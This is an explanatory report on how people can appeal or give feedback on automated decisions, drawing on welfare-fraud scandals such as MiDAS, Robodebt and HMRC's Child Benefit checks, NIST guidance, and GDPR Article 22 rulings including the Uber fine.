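# Appeals and User Feedback on Automated Decisions

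## What are appeals and feedback on automated decisions?

Organisations increasingly use software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether a family keeps a benefit, a bank grants a loan, or a post stays online. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software either makes or effectively determines through its output. The person it concerns is the decision subject. A decision subject can appeal, which means asking someone to review a particular decision and change it. A person who uses the system can give feedback on its output by rating it or reporting a fault. Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge a decision and, if it is wrong, get it reversed. The law in some places requires some degree of contestability.

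### Two cases

Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames in England, took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew home to Heathrow. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, later wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, and asked him to complete 12 pages of paperwork. *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, an article by the investigative news site The Detail, describes his case. HMRC had compared its benefit records with Home Office travel data, which included airline bookings that nobody had used, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The payments stopped because the software had found a departure without a matching return, not because anyone had scored Mr Pilbrow for fraud.

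For someone in his position, a successful challenge changes the decision itself. HMRC told MPs that when it confirmed that people were eligible, it apologised, reinstated their awards and backdated the payments.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot when the local benefits office opens, gets the wrong hours and presses "not helpful". This is a relevance rating, a short answer on whether a result was relevant or helpful. It usually changes nothing for the person who gives it, because nobody reopens the question or sends a corrected answer. But the operator collects thousands of ratings and may change the system for later users if enough of them agree.

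User ratings have an effect only if somebody reads them. Under the State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on AI use, the person responsible for a tool should be able to promise, before its use continues, that "a human will actually see" a report of a wrong or misleading output and that repeated problems will change the system. The person who made the report gets nothing directly from this promise. For higher-risk uses, the user must also be able to escalate an issue to a human for review and response, which makes feedback more like an appeal.

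The user of an automated system and the person its decision affects are often different people. With a chatbot, they are usually the same person. With a system that flags suspicious benefit claims, the user is a caseworker and the decision subject is a claimant who never sees the system. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, has examined such systems in five European countries. In an earlier investigation of another European city, it found that few of the welfare recipients under investigation knew that an automated system had scored them. A caseworker might honestly rate a flag as helpful because it saved an hour's work, even though the claimant had done nothing wrong. Collecting more ratings from caseworkers would not capture the claimant's side.

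### From a score to a decision

Many systems reach a decision in two steps. A model first turns facts about a person into a score, and a threshold then turns the score into an action. Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city developed to screen new applications, worked this way. It used 15 facts about each applicant to calculate a risk score, and the city sent anyone scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. A flag did not mean refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. In France the family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million suspicion scores a month and uses them to choose whom to check, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). (La Quadrature, a digital rights group, supports a lawsuit against the algorithm.)

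Whether such systems make automated decisions is partly a question of degree. In a written answer of October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions stated that it does not use AI or machine learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. However, it is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, and it says that staff make every decision. The model only selects cases if staff look at each one afresh, but its output determines the outcome if they mostly approve what it suggests. Either way, the review itself is a burden on claimants. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 percent of these reviews identify a payment error (a figure for reviews in general, not for the new model).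 The other claimants still go through the review, and they have no decision to appeal until it ends.

A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but didn't. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and adds false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag. Recall is the share of cases deserving a flag that got one.

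The percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for Amsterdam's original model are enough to work out both measures. Per 1,000 applicants in each group they come to:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly passed over (false negatives) | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly passed over | 393 | 226 |
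| Precision | 60% | 67% |
| Recall | 44% | 59% |

The model had higher precision for non-Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of its flags were correct. But among people who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. A single accuracy or precision figure would not show this difference.

Precision also falls when fewer applicants warrant investigation. In the table about half did, much as in the data on which the city trained the model. In ordinary practice the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of benefit recipients. If 7 percent was also the true share deserving a flag, and the model caught and missed people at the rates in the Dutch column, it would correctly flag about 31 of 1,000 applicants and wrongly flag about 240, a precision of roughly 11 percent. These assumptions are crude, but the city did run into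 this kind of problem. When it used a revised version of the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, investigations mostly went up while the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the tool as out of use.

### The cases nobody hears about

Appeals cannot be used to count false negatives, because that requires examining the people the system did not flag, and hardly anyone appeals a decision in their own favour. Appeals therefore reveal wrongful refusals and flags but not wrongful approvals. Some wrongful refusals also go unappealed because people give up, miss the deadline or never learn that they could object. This distortion is called selection bias, because the cases that are appealed differ from the rest.

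HMRC's travel-data exercise shows how large the gap can be. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC first suspended payments on 23,794 claims and by April 2026 had confirmed that 59 percent of them were eligible. The precision of the suspensions was therefore at most 41 percent, since some of the remaining claimants may have been eligible but unable to prove it. (The auditors also refer to "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning, but do not explain how this fits with 59 percent, which would be about 14,000.) Yet HMRC observed that complaints and compensation had stayed low, with £3,200 paid in total to 51 people, so an official who looked only at complaints would have concluded that little had gone wrong.

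The same bias can enter a system before anyone uses it. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, so the model learned from caseworkers' choices of whom to investigate, including any prejudice in those choices. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) describe a Dutch monitoring list of citizens suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal connected with a person on the list and passed it to caseworkers. Until 2019, the list also supplied data for training and testing those models, so past suspicions influenced what the models flagged later.

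An audit sample avoids this problem. Reviewers re-examine randomly chosen decisions, including those that nobody contested, to estimate the error rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong by a stated standard.

User feedback also has selection problems, which depend on the kind of feedback. Explicit feedback is what users state when asked, such as a thumb up or down, a star rating or a report. Implicit feedback is what an operator infers from behaviour, such as a click or a repeated question. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it comes only from people who choose to give it. Implicit feedback covers nearly everyone who uses the system, but operators have to guess what it means. A user who repeats a question may be dissatisfied or may be checking the answer, and one who leaves after a single answer may have found what they needed or given up.

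### Appeal, recourse, explanation, complaint and audit

Writers on the subject often blur several neighbouring terms.

An **appeal** is a request to change a specific decision. The organisation that made the decision may reconsider it (internal review), or an independent body may do so (external review).

**Recourse** is a change a person can make to their own situation to get a better decision next time, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. The first decision is assumed to be correct. Recourse would not have helped Mr Pilbrow, who had nothing to change.

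An **explanation** gives the reasons for a decision. It can help someone appeal, but it doesn't give them a way to do so. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a scenario involving South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which goes to people with almost no income. An unemployed applicant collects relatives' money for an aunt's funeral, an automated bank check finds the deposits, and the agency refuses the grant. The applicant learns that the reason was the money in the account but gets no chance to say what it was for. An appeal process did exist, but Gaffley's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* points out that it ran only online, which made it hard to use for anyone without a phone or data.

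A **complaint** is an objection to how an organisation behaved, such as a rude letter or a long delay. The organisation can uphold a complaint without changing its decision.

An **audit**, such as the National Audit Office's inquiry into HMRC, examines the system or a body of decisions, whether or not anyone has objected.

### What a channel is for

A channel for appeals and feedback may give the person a remedy, give people a voice in the process, and supply evidence about the system. HMRC did this unevenly. It reinstated payments and paid families what they had missed, but only after they had gone without the money. Claimants had little voice at first because HMRC stopped payments before asking questions. From March 2026 it gave them a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, and let them send evidence online.

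HMRC did get some rough feedback from claimants. Calls about the exercise rose in October 2025, and HMRC soon brought back a step it had dropped after the pilot, checking for the claimant in Pay As You Earn, the payroll tax system. But HMRC had little means of learning from its many contacts with claimants. Its performance measures tracked compliance outcomes, and it could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited to get their payments back.

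A channel can provide a remedy, evidence or voice without providing the other two. For example, a tribunal that reverses a decision without telling anyone why provides a remedy but no evidence. An organisation may also collect millions of ratings as evidence without offering anyone a remedy. Voice is the hardest of the three to define, because an organisation can listen to people and change nothing. In comments on a draft of the US government's guidance on AI risk, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) argued that communities affected by AI must have more than a "consultative" role in how organisations develop it.

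### Measure 3.3

That guidance became the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The framework divides AI risk management into functions, one of which, Measure, covers testing and tracking. Its subcategory Measure 3.3 calls for organisations to set up processes through which "end users and impacted communities" can report problems and appeal outcomes, and to integrate those processes into their metrics for evaluating the system.

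Measure 3.3 treats reports and appeals as parts of one arrangement. NIST's *Measure* playbook explains that the people who build and run a system may be unable to see or recognise many of its effects, so they need to hear from those who use it and those it affects. An organisation that counted only ratings would learn about its users, while one that counted only appeals would learn about the decision subjects who objected but nothing about the faults that users notice every day. Counting both would still miss people who keep silent, but fewer of them.

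NIST suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeal requests, and measuring how many people take part in feedback and how many know that they can. The last measure helps in assessing selection bias. If appeals are rare and most decision subjects have never heard of the procedure, the low number is weak evidence of the quality of the decisions. In the same function, NIST also suggests comparing feedback from users and communities with the organisation's own performance measures, which can show where the two disagree.

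The subcategory names end users and impacted communities separately, but the suggested action on appeals mentions only "end user appeal requests". In a benefits system, the end user is the caseworker, who has no reason to appeal. An organisation that followed the wording literally could look only for appeals from caseworkers, find none, and miss any from claimants.

NIST's framework is voluntary, so Measure 3.3 gives a decision subject no right to an appeal. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Measure 3.3 mentions none of these topics, though NIST plans to update the playbook once the revision is done.

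## Why should people be able to challenge an automated decision?

People defend a right to challenge automated decisions for different reasons, and the reason affects what an appeal process should look like. A process meant to correct mistakes has failed if it corrects few of them, but if the purpose is to treat people with respect, a hearing may be worthwhile even when the decision stands.

### Correcting errors

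Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, and the person affected often knows a fact that the organisation does not. Mr Pilbrow, for example, knew that he had flown home from Vienna. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error affecting many people, which improves the system and saves money in the long run.

The argument holds only if people who receive wrong decisions appeal, reviewers recognise the mistakes, and somebody looks for the same mistake in other cases. Where this doesn't happen, someone who cares only about errors should prefer an audit of randomly chosen decisions.

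### Due process

In American law, due process requires the state to give people notice and a chance to respond when it takes their liberty or property. In the 2008 law article *Technological Due Process*, Citron argued that automation can leave these procedures in place while making them nearly useless. A notice without meaningful reasons discourages people from seeking a hearing and leaves those who do with little to argue. Hearing officers also tend to presume that the computer is right.

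An expert could explain how the system reached its result. But under the Supreme Court's test in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), American courts decide whether to require extra procedure partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron thinks the test would usually rule out the expert, because deciphering a system has a high fixed cost while the benefit is spread over many cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analysis costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $5,000. The expert would seem too expensive to a court that considers only this claimant, even if the same fault affects 1,000 people and the analysis would protect $5 million.

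Citron also observed that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code. An appeal against one decision may therefore be about a rule that nobody published or debated. She proposed that official quality control should partly replace hearings in which the individual has to make the case.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) note that American proposals have concentrated on regulating whole systems, and they argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process. A law creating such a right may fix the notice, the deadlines and the time for a reply, or it may only declare that people can contest a decision and leave the details to others. It may also state the grounds on which a decision counts as wrong, or provide only a procedure for complaining. In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Hirsbrunner,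 Kleemann and Tahraoui would put the burden on the operator to prove that the decision was fair.

### Dignity and voice

People may value a hearing regardless of its result. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, describes disputes they staged in the laboratory. Participants, whether or not they won, tended to rate a procedure as fairer when a third party made the decision but the disputants controlled how their own side was presented. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it helped them get a fair result.

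An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) suggests that having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the outcome. The experimenters gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the target was settled, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it as fairer than those who had no say. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts, concluded that fair treatment did more than favourable outcomes to make people see authorities as legitimate.

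Organisations can also use these findings cynically. If people feel better after speaking, even when it is too late to change the decision, an organisation could win goodwill with a comment box that nobody reads. An argument based on dignity therefore needs more support than satisfaction ratings. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) suggests one alternative, which is to treat contestation as a way for people to exercise autonomy over decisions that significantly affect them, and so as a right they hold whether or not it pleases them.

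### Holding power to account

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Calo and Citron argue that government agencies should adopt technology only when it strengthens the basis of their legitimacy. Abiri applies a similar idea to private companies as well in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). He defines legitimacy as people's belief that those with power over them use it rightfully. Accurate decisions don't guarantee that belief, so he wants people to have accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress.

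On the accountability view, an appeal makes officials give reasons to somebody they do not control. Internal review does that only weakly, so accountability is a reason for external review and for publishing the results. The argument that appeals correct errors instead supports using whichever reviewer makes the fewest mistakes.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud and assess penalties. The software used logic trees that could lead to a fraud finding solely because a claimant did not return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in Cahoo v. SAS, available on FindLaw. The agency then took money from claimants' wages and tax refunds.

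For many findings, the agency spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Claimants had a right to appeal, and Grant Bauserman used it. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. It did not declare its finding "null and void" until September, and it later returned his money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed his chance to protest because the agency sent its notices to an online account that he had stopped using when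 his benefits ended.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, inadequate notice in 2014 prevented people from appealing in time. The auditor also found that when people did appeal, only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld. The appeals were a strong sign that the system was making mistakes, but each successful appeal settled only one person's case.

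The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. Mr Bauserman sued that September, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for an inquiry. The agency then reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. It reversed about 70 percent of them. Among the 40,195 that the software had decided alone, it reversed 85 percent, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). (The 93 percent that often appears in articles about MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review.)

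Some reversals did not prove the claimant innocent. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. The original decisions were still wrong, because the agency had accused these people without adequate evidence.

Getting the money back took years. In early 2019 about 500 people had still not claimed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Mr Bauserman's class action ended in 2022 with a $20 million settlement that excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), Lillian Scott was still trying to challenge the agency's fraud finding in the Michigan Court of Appeals after the agency had refused her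 late appeal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. For years it reclaimed the whole amount, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing receipt or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. It labelled many of these parents fraudsters. A self-learning model selected applications for manual checks, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who did these checks were not told why the model had scored an application as risky.

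Parents could object and go to court, but this rarely helped. The tax administration withheld relevant documents in some cases. More importantly, the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. The rule itself was the problem, so a judge who checked a repayment demand against it would have found that the official had applied it correctly. A persistent lawyer, a critical report by the National Ombudsman in 2017, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the scandal to light. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. The number of affected parents was first put at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000.

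The error-correction argument explains what went wrong here only if it covers mistakes in the rules as well as mistakes in applying them. The accountability argument explains it better, because it is about whether anyone with the power to change the rule had to hear how it was affecting people.

### Australia's Robodebt

Under Robodebt, which ran for about four years until late 2019, the Australian government matched welfare payments with tax records and automatically demanded repayment of supposed debts. Like Michigan, it averaged income, dividing a person's annual earnings equally across 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$13,000 in half a year, then claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income, would appear to have concealed A$500 a fortnight.

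As Lyons and colleagues explain, the government had the legal duty to prove a debt, but its letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. Some recipients successfully appealed to the administrative appeals tribunal. Tribunal members overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions and the government did not appeal against them, so there was no public ruling that the government had to follow.

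Thousands of people never contested their notices. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after lawyers launched a class action in November 2019. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. The Australian case is the clearest of the three because reviewers identified the central fault early but could stop it only for the person whose case they were reviewing.

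### What Australian organisations wanted from contestability

In April 2019, while Robodebt was still running, the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI ethics and asked the public for comments. The paper proposed eight voluntary principles, including contestability, the principle that there should be an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affects a person. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress.

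Some of the respondents treated contestability as a democratic principle in itself, and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. They mostly agreed that it should protect individuals from more powerful decision-makers. Many wanted it to be an enforceable right, with remedies such as a new decision or compensation.

Most submissions described the procedures that already apply to human decisions, with internal review followed by an ombudsman, regulator or court. A person would learn of the decision and their right to contest it, then receive an explanation, ask for a review and get a new decision. None described how a person would submit the request for review.

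Respondents disagreed more about scope. Several wanted people to be able to challenge the training data, the system's design or its effect on a group. Because a single refused applicant usually can't see discrimination, some recommended class actions and challenges by other bodies on people's behalf. These would have addressed Robodebt better than a right to dispute one output.

The sample leaned towards business and academia. Only four of the 65 submissions came from community organisations and six from individuals, so these views come largely from people who would run an appeal process or study it.

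### Does an appeal option make a decision seem fairer?

Procedural justice research suggests that it should, but experiments with automated decisions have produced mixed results.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on social media content moderation. They gave some participants different ways to appeal against an unfavourable decision and others no appeal, then measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs improved any of these ratings compared with no appeal. In written responses, participants disputed the decision, but many also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and inconsistent enforcement. The appeals may not have improved the ratings because an appeal form does not address these wider objections.

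Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a loan approval scenario and varied the explanations, human oversight, ability to contest the decision and size of the stakes. The ability to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved ratings of the information provided. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Borrowers generally accept that a lender must decide who gets a loan, while many users question whether a platform should police their posts at all. An appeal may improve people's view of a procedure whose purpose they already accept. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in several other ways and neither followed people through a real refusal that cost them money. Even a consistent positive effect on people's views would not show that the decisions had become any better.

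### The case against appeals

**Appeals put work on the people a decision has harmed.** The consultancy KPMG wrote in its response to the Australian consultation that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same criticism using a case from 2020, when exam authorities replaced tests cancelled in the pandemic with statistical predictions. If the predictions favoured wealthy schools, appeals would leave inflated grades untouched and would probably help wealthy students most, because they have more resources to contest a low grade. The essay recommends mandatory audits or an ombudsman instead.

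Audits would have found errors that appeals missed in Michigan, where most of the wrongly accused never appealed. But an audit that only estimates an error rate would not return Mr Broe's tax refund. Kaminski and Urban support using both. Governments can also reduce the burden of appealing by making the organisation prove its case and by continuing payments until a reviewer has decided. Otherwise, an appeal can succeed too late to help. In 2009 Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*.

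**An appeal process can make a bad system look acceptable.** Lyons and colleagues cite AI Now Institute research that found governments had pointed to their appeals processes when resisting oversight and reform. Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can legitimate how Meta moderates content but not the fact that Meta holds so much power over public speech.

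This objection is right about appeals that affect only the individual case, but abolishing them would leave officials with even less to answer for. It would be better to use appeals to correct the system, for example by publishing the results and requiring the organisation to suspend automated decisions when most appeals succeed, a rule that could have stopped MiDAS.

**Appeals cost money and people may abuse them.** In the Australian consultation, Adobe warned that internal review could burden small businesses, and a university group asked whether many objections at once would slow decision-making. People may also game the system by learning its criteria and adapting their answers.

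The cost of appeals has to be weighed against the cost of errors. Michigan refunded $20.8 million and paid another $20 million to settle the class action. The Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS, according to Psyche, and an agency that profits from penalties has little reason to make them easy to dispute. *The Right to Game AI-Systems* argues in its abstract that gaming automated systems is legitimate in insurance, health and welfare, and should count as a form of contestation. That goes too far if it covers false statements. A more modest case for appeals is that they let a reviewer check the evidence, whereas someone who quietly adjusts an online form may never reach a reviewer.

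**A human reviewer may make more mistakes than the software.** This is the most serious objection, because it threatens the argument that appeals correct errors. Psyche cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human judgement to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more errors. The National Australia Bank also warned that people who remake a decision can introduce bias and inconsistency.

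In Michigan, about 44 percent of fraud findings were wrong when staff worked with MiDAS, compared with 85 percent when the software decided alone. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have done better partly because their cases were easier or clearer. Their error rate was still very high, and staff who applied the same averaged wages as the software reached the same wrong conclusions.

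The reasons for the reversals suggest when a second look is worthwhile. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The averaging was at fault in 72 percent of them. In another 22.5 percent, the reviewers had information that the original decision lacked, because they had reached the claimant or documents had arrived late. Meehl compared people with formulas that predict an outcome from much the same facts. His finding therefore gives little reason to think that a reviewer with new facts, or with the authority to reject a faulty rule, would do worse than the software.

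## What rights of appeal does the law give?

Much of the law that lets people appeal automated decisions is older than the software that makes them. Mr Bauserman could protest against his fraud finding because Michigan let claimants protest against any such finding, whether a clerk or a computer had made it. Since 2018 legislators have added rights that apply specifically to automated decisions. These rights differ in their trigger, meaning the feature of a decision that makes the right apply, and in what the person gets, which ranges from a new decision by a human to a line in a privacy policy.

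### Decisions that software makes alone

The best known of these rights is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without human intervention.

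An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, must meet stricter conditions.

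Under Article 22, the organisation that made the decision provides the human intervention, so the review is internal. For external review, people can complain to their national data protection authority or go to court.

The word "solely" gives organisations two obvious ways around the rule. A lender could have a clerk confirm every refusal the software proposes. Or it could buy scores from another company, so that the scoring company claims to have decided nothing and the lender claims its own staff decided.

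*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA judgment, dealt with scores that lenders buy from another company. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

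The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender relied heavily on the score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have had to explain the result to OQ. SCHUFA could have refused because it had not decided anything, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

This makes the rule harder to avoid, but only where the score largely determines the decision. The court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, but it did not set a percentage. By the same reasoning, a fraud model probably counts as making decisions if caseworkers act on nearly all its flags. Amsterdam's welfare model would have been borderline for a different reason, because a court would first have to decide whether being investigated affects a person significantly enough for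 the rule to apply.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This helps the many people who never object, because a regulator can act without waiting for them to complain. The court held that where national law authorises automated decisions, the law's safeguards must include human intervention and the chance to challenge the result.

Regulators have addressed human reviewers who confirm every automated decision. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, argued in draft guidance of March 2025 that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it. This is hard to check from outside, because the person affected sees a letter with a name at the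 bottom and cannot tell whether that reviewer spent 20 minutes on the file or two seconds.

### The explanation that goes with the right

The GDPR also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what this phrase means.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation didn't help her, and it suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of what the firm had told the phone company. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had to give her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing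 the ruling decided the firm had already done enough.

The next court to hear the case appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals it used to assign those values. He also wanted the firm to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after, so that she could check hers against them.

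The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The court suggested that, for a credit score, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A firm might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

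The court held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. An organisation must therefore explain the decision while the person can still contest it.

Trade secrets can still limit what the person sees, but the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. It protects the company's method, but the person must rely on an official to notice a mistake that she might have spotted herself.

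OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year. She won her first judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. Few people would pursue a case for this long, so these judgments mainly help later applicants, whose lenders now know what the law requires.

### The Uber fine

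In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule against fully automated decisions. The case involves both subjects of this report, because passengers' ratings led directly to automated decisions about drivers.

Between 2018 and 2022, the AP found, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer reviews. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or if reviews were too low, and made the deactivation permanent if low reviews persisted. "There was no human assessment here," the AP wrote in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026). Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

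Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software looked for two kinds of fraud, unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. Both have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appeared, which a human reviewer could have asked the driver about.

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. A driver who doesn't know that software closed their account has no reason to ask for a human to review the decision. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities.

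The case started in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020 and says it had already led to two smaller fines, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The decision on the closed accounts therefore came about six years after the complaint.

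Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company denies that software ever made permanent deactivation decisions. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying that 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

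The dispute about permanent deactivation is factual, and the court will need Uber's records to resolve it. CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the temporary and the permanent closures for low ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud. That ruling concerned other drivers, but it is a reason to ask what Uber's human reviews consisted of.

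Letting drivers dispute a suspension is not enough of a defence on its own, because Article 22 concerns how an organisation makes the decision, and a later appeal does not add human involvement to a decision that software has already made. The appeal process would help Uber only if it could also show that one of the exceptions applied, for example that automatic closure was necessary for its contract with drivers. Even then, as Paganini points out, the court would have to establish whether the process existed between 2018 and 2022 or came later.

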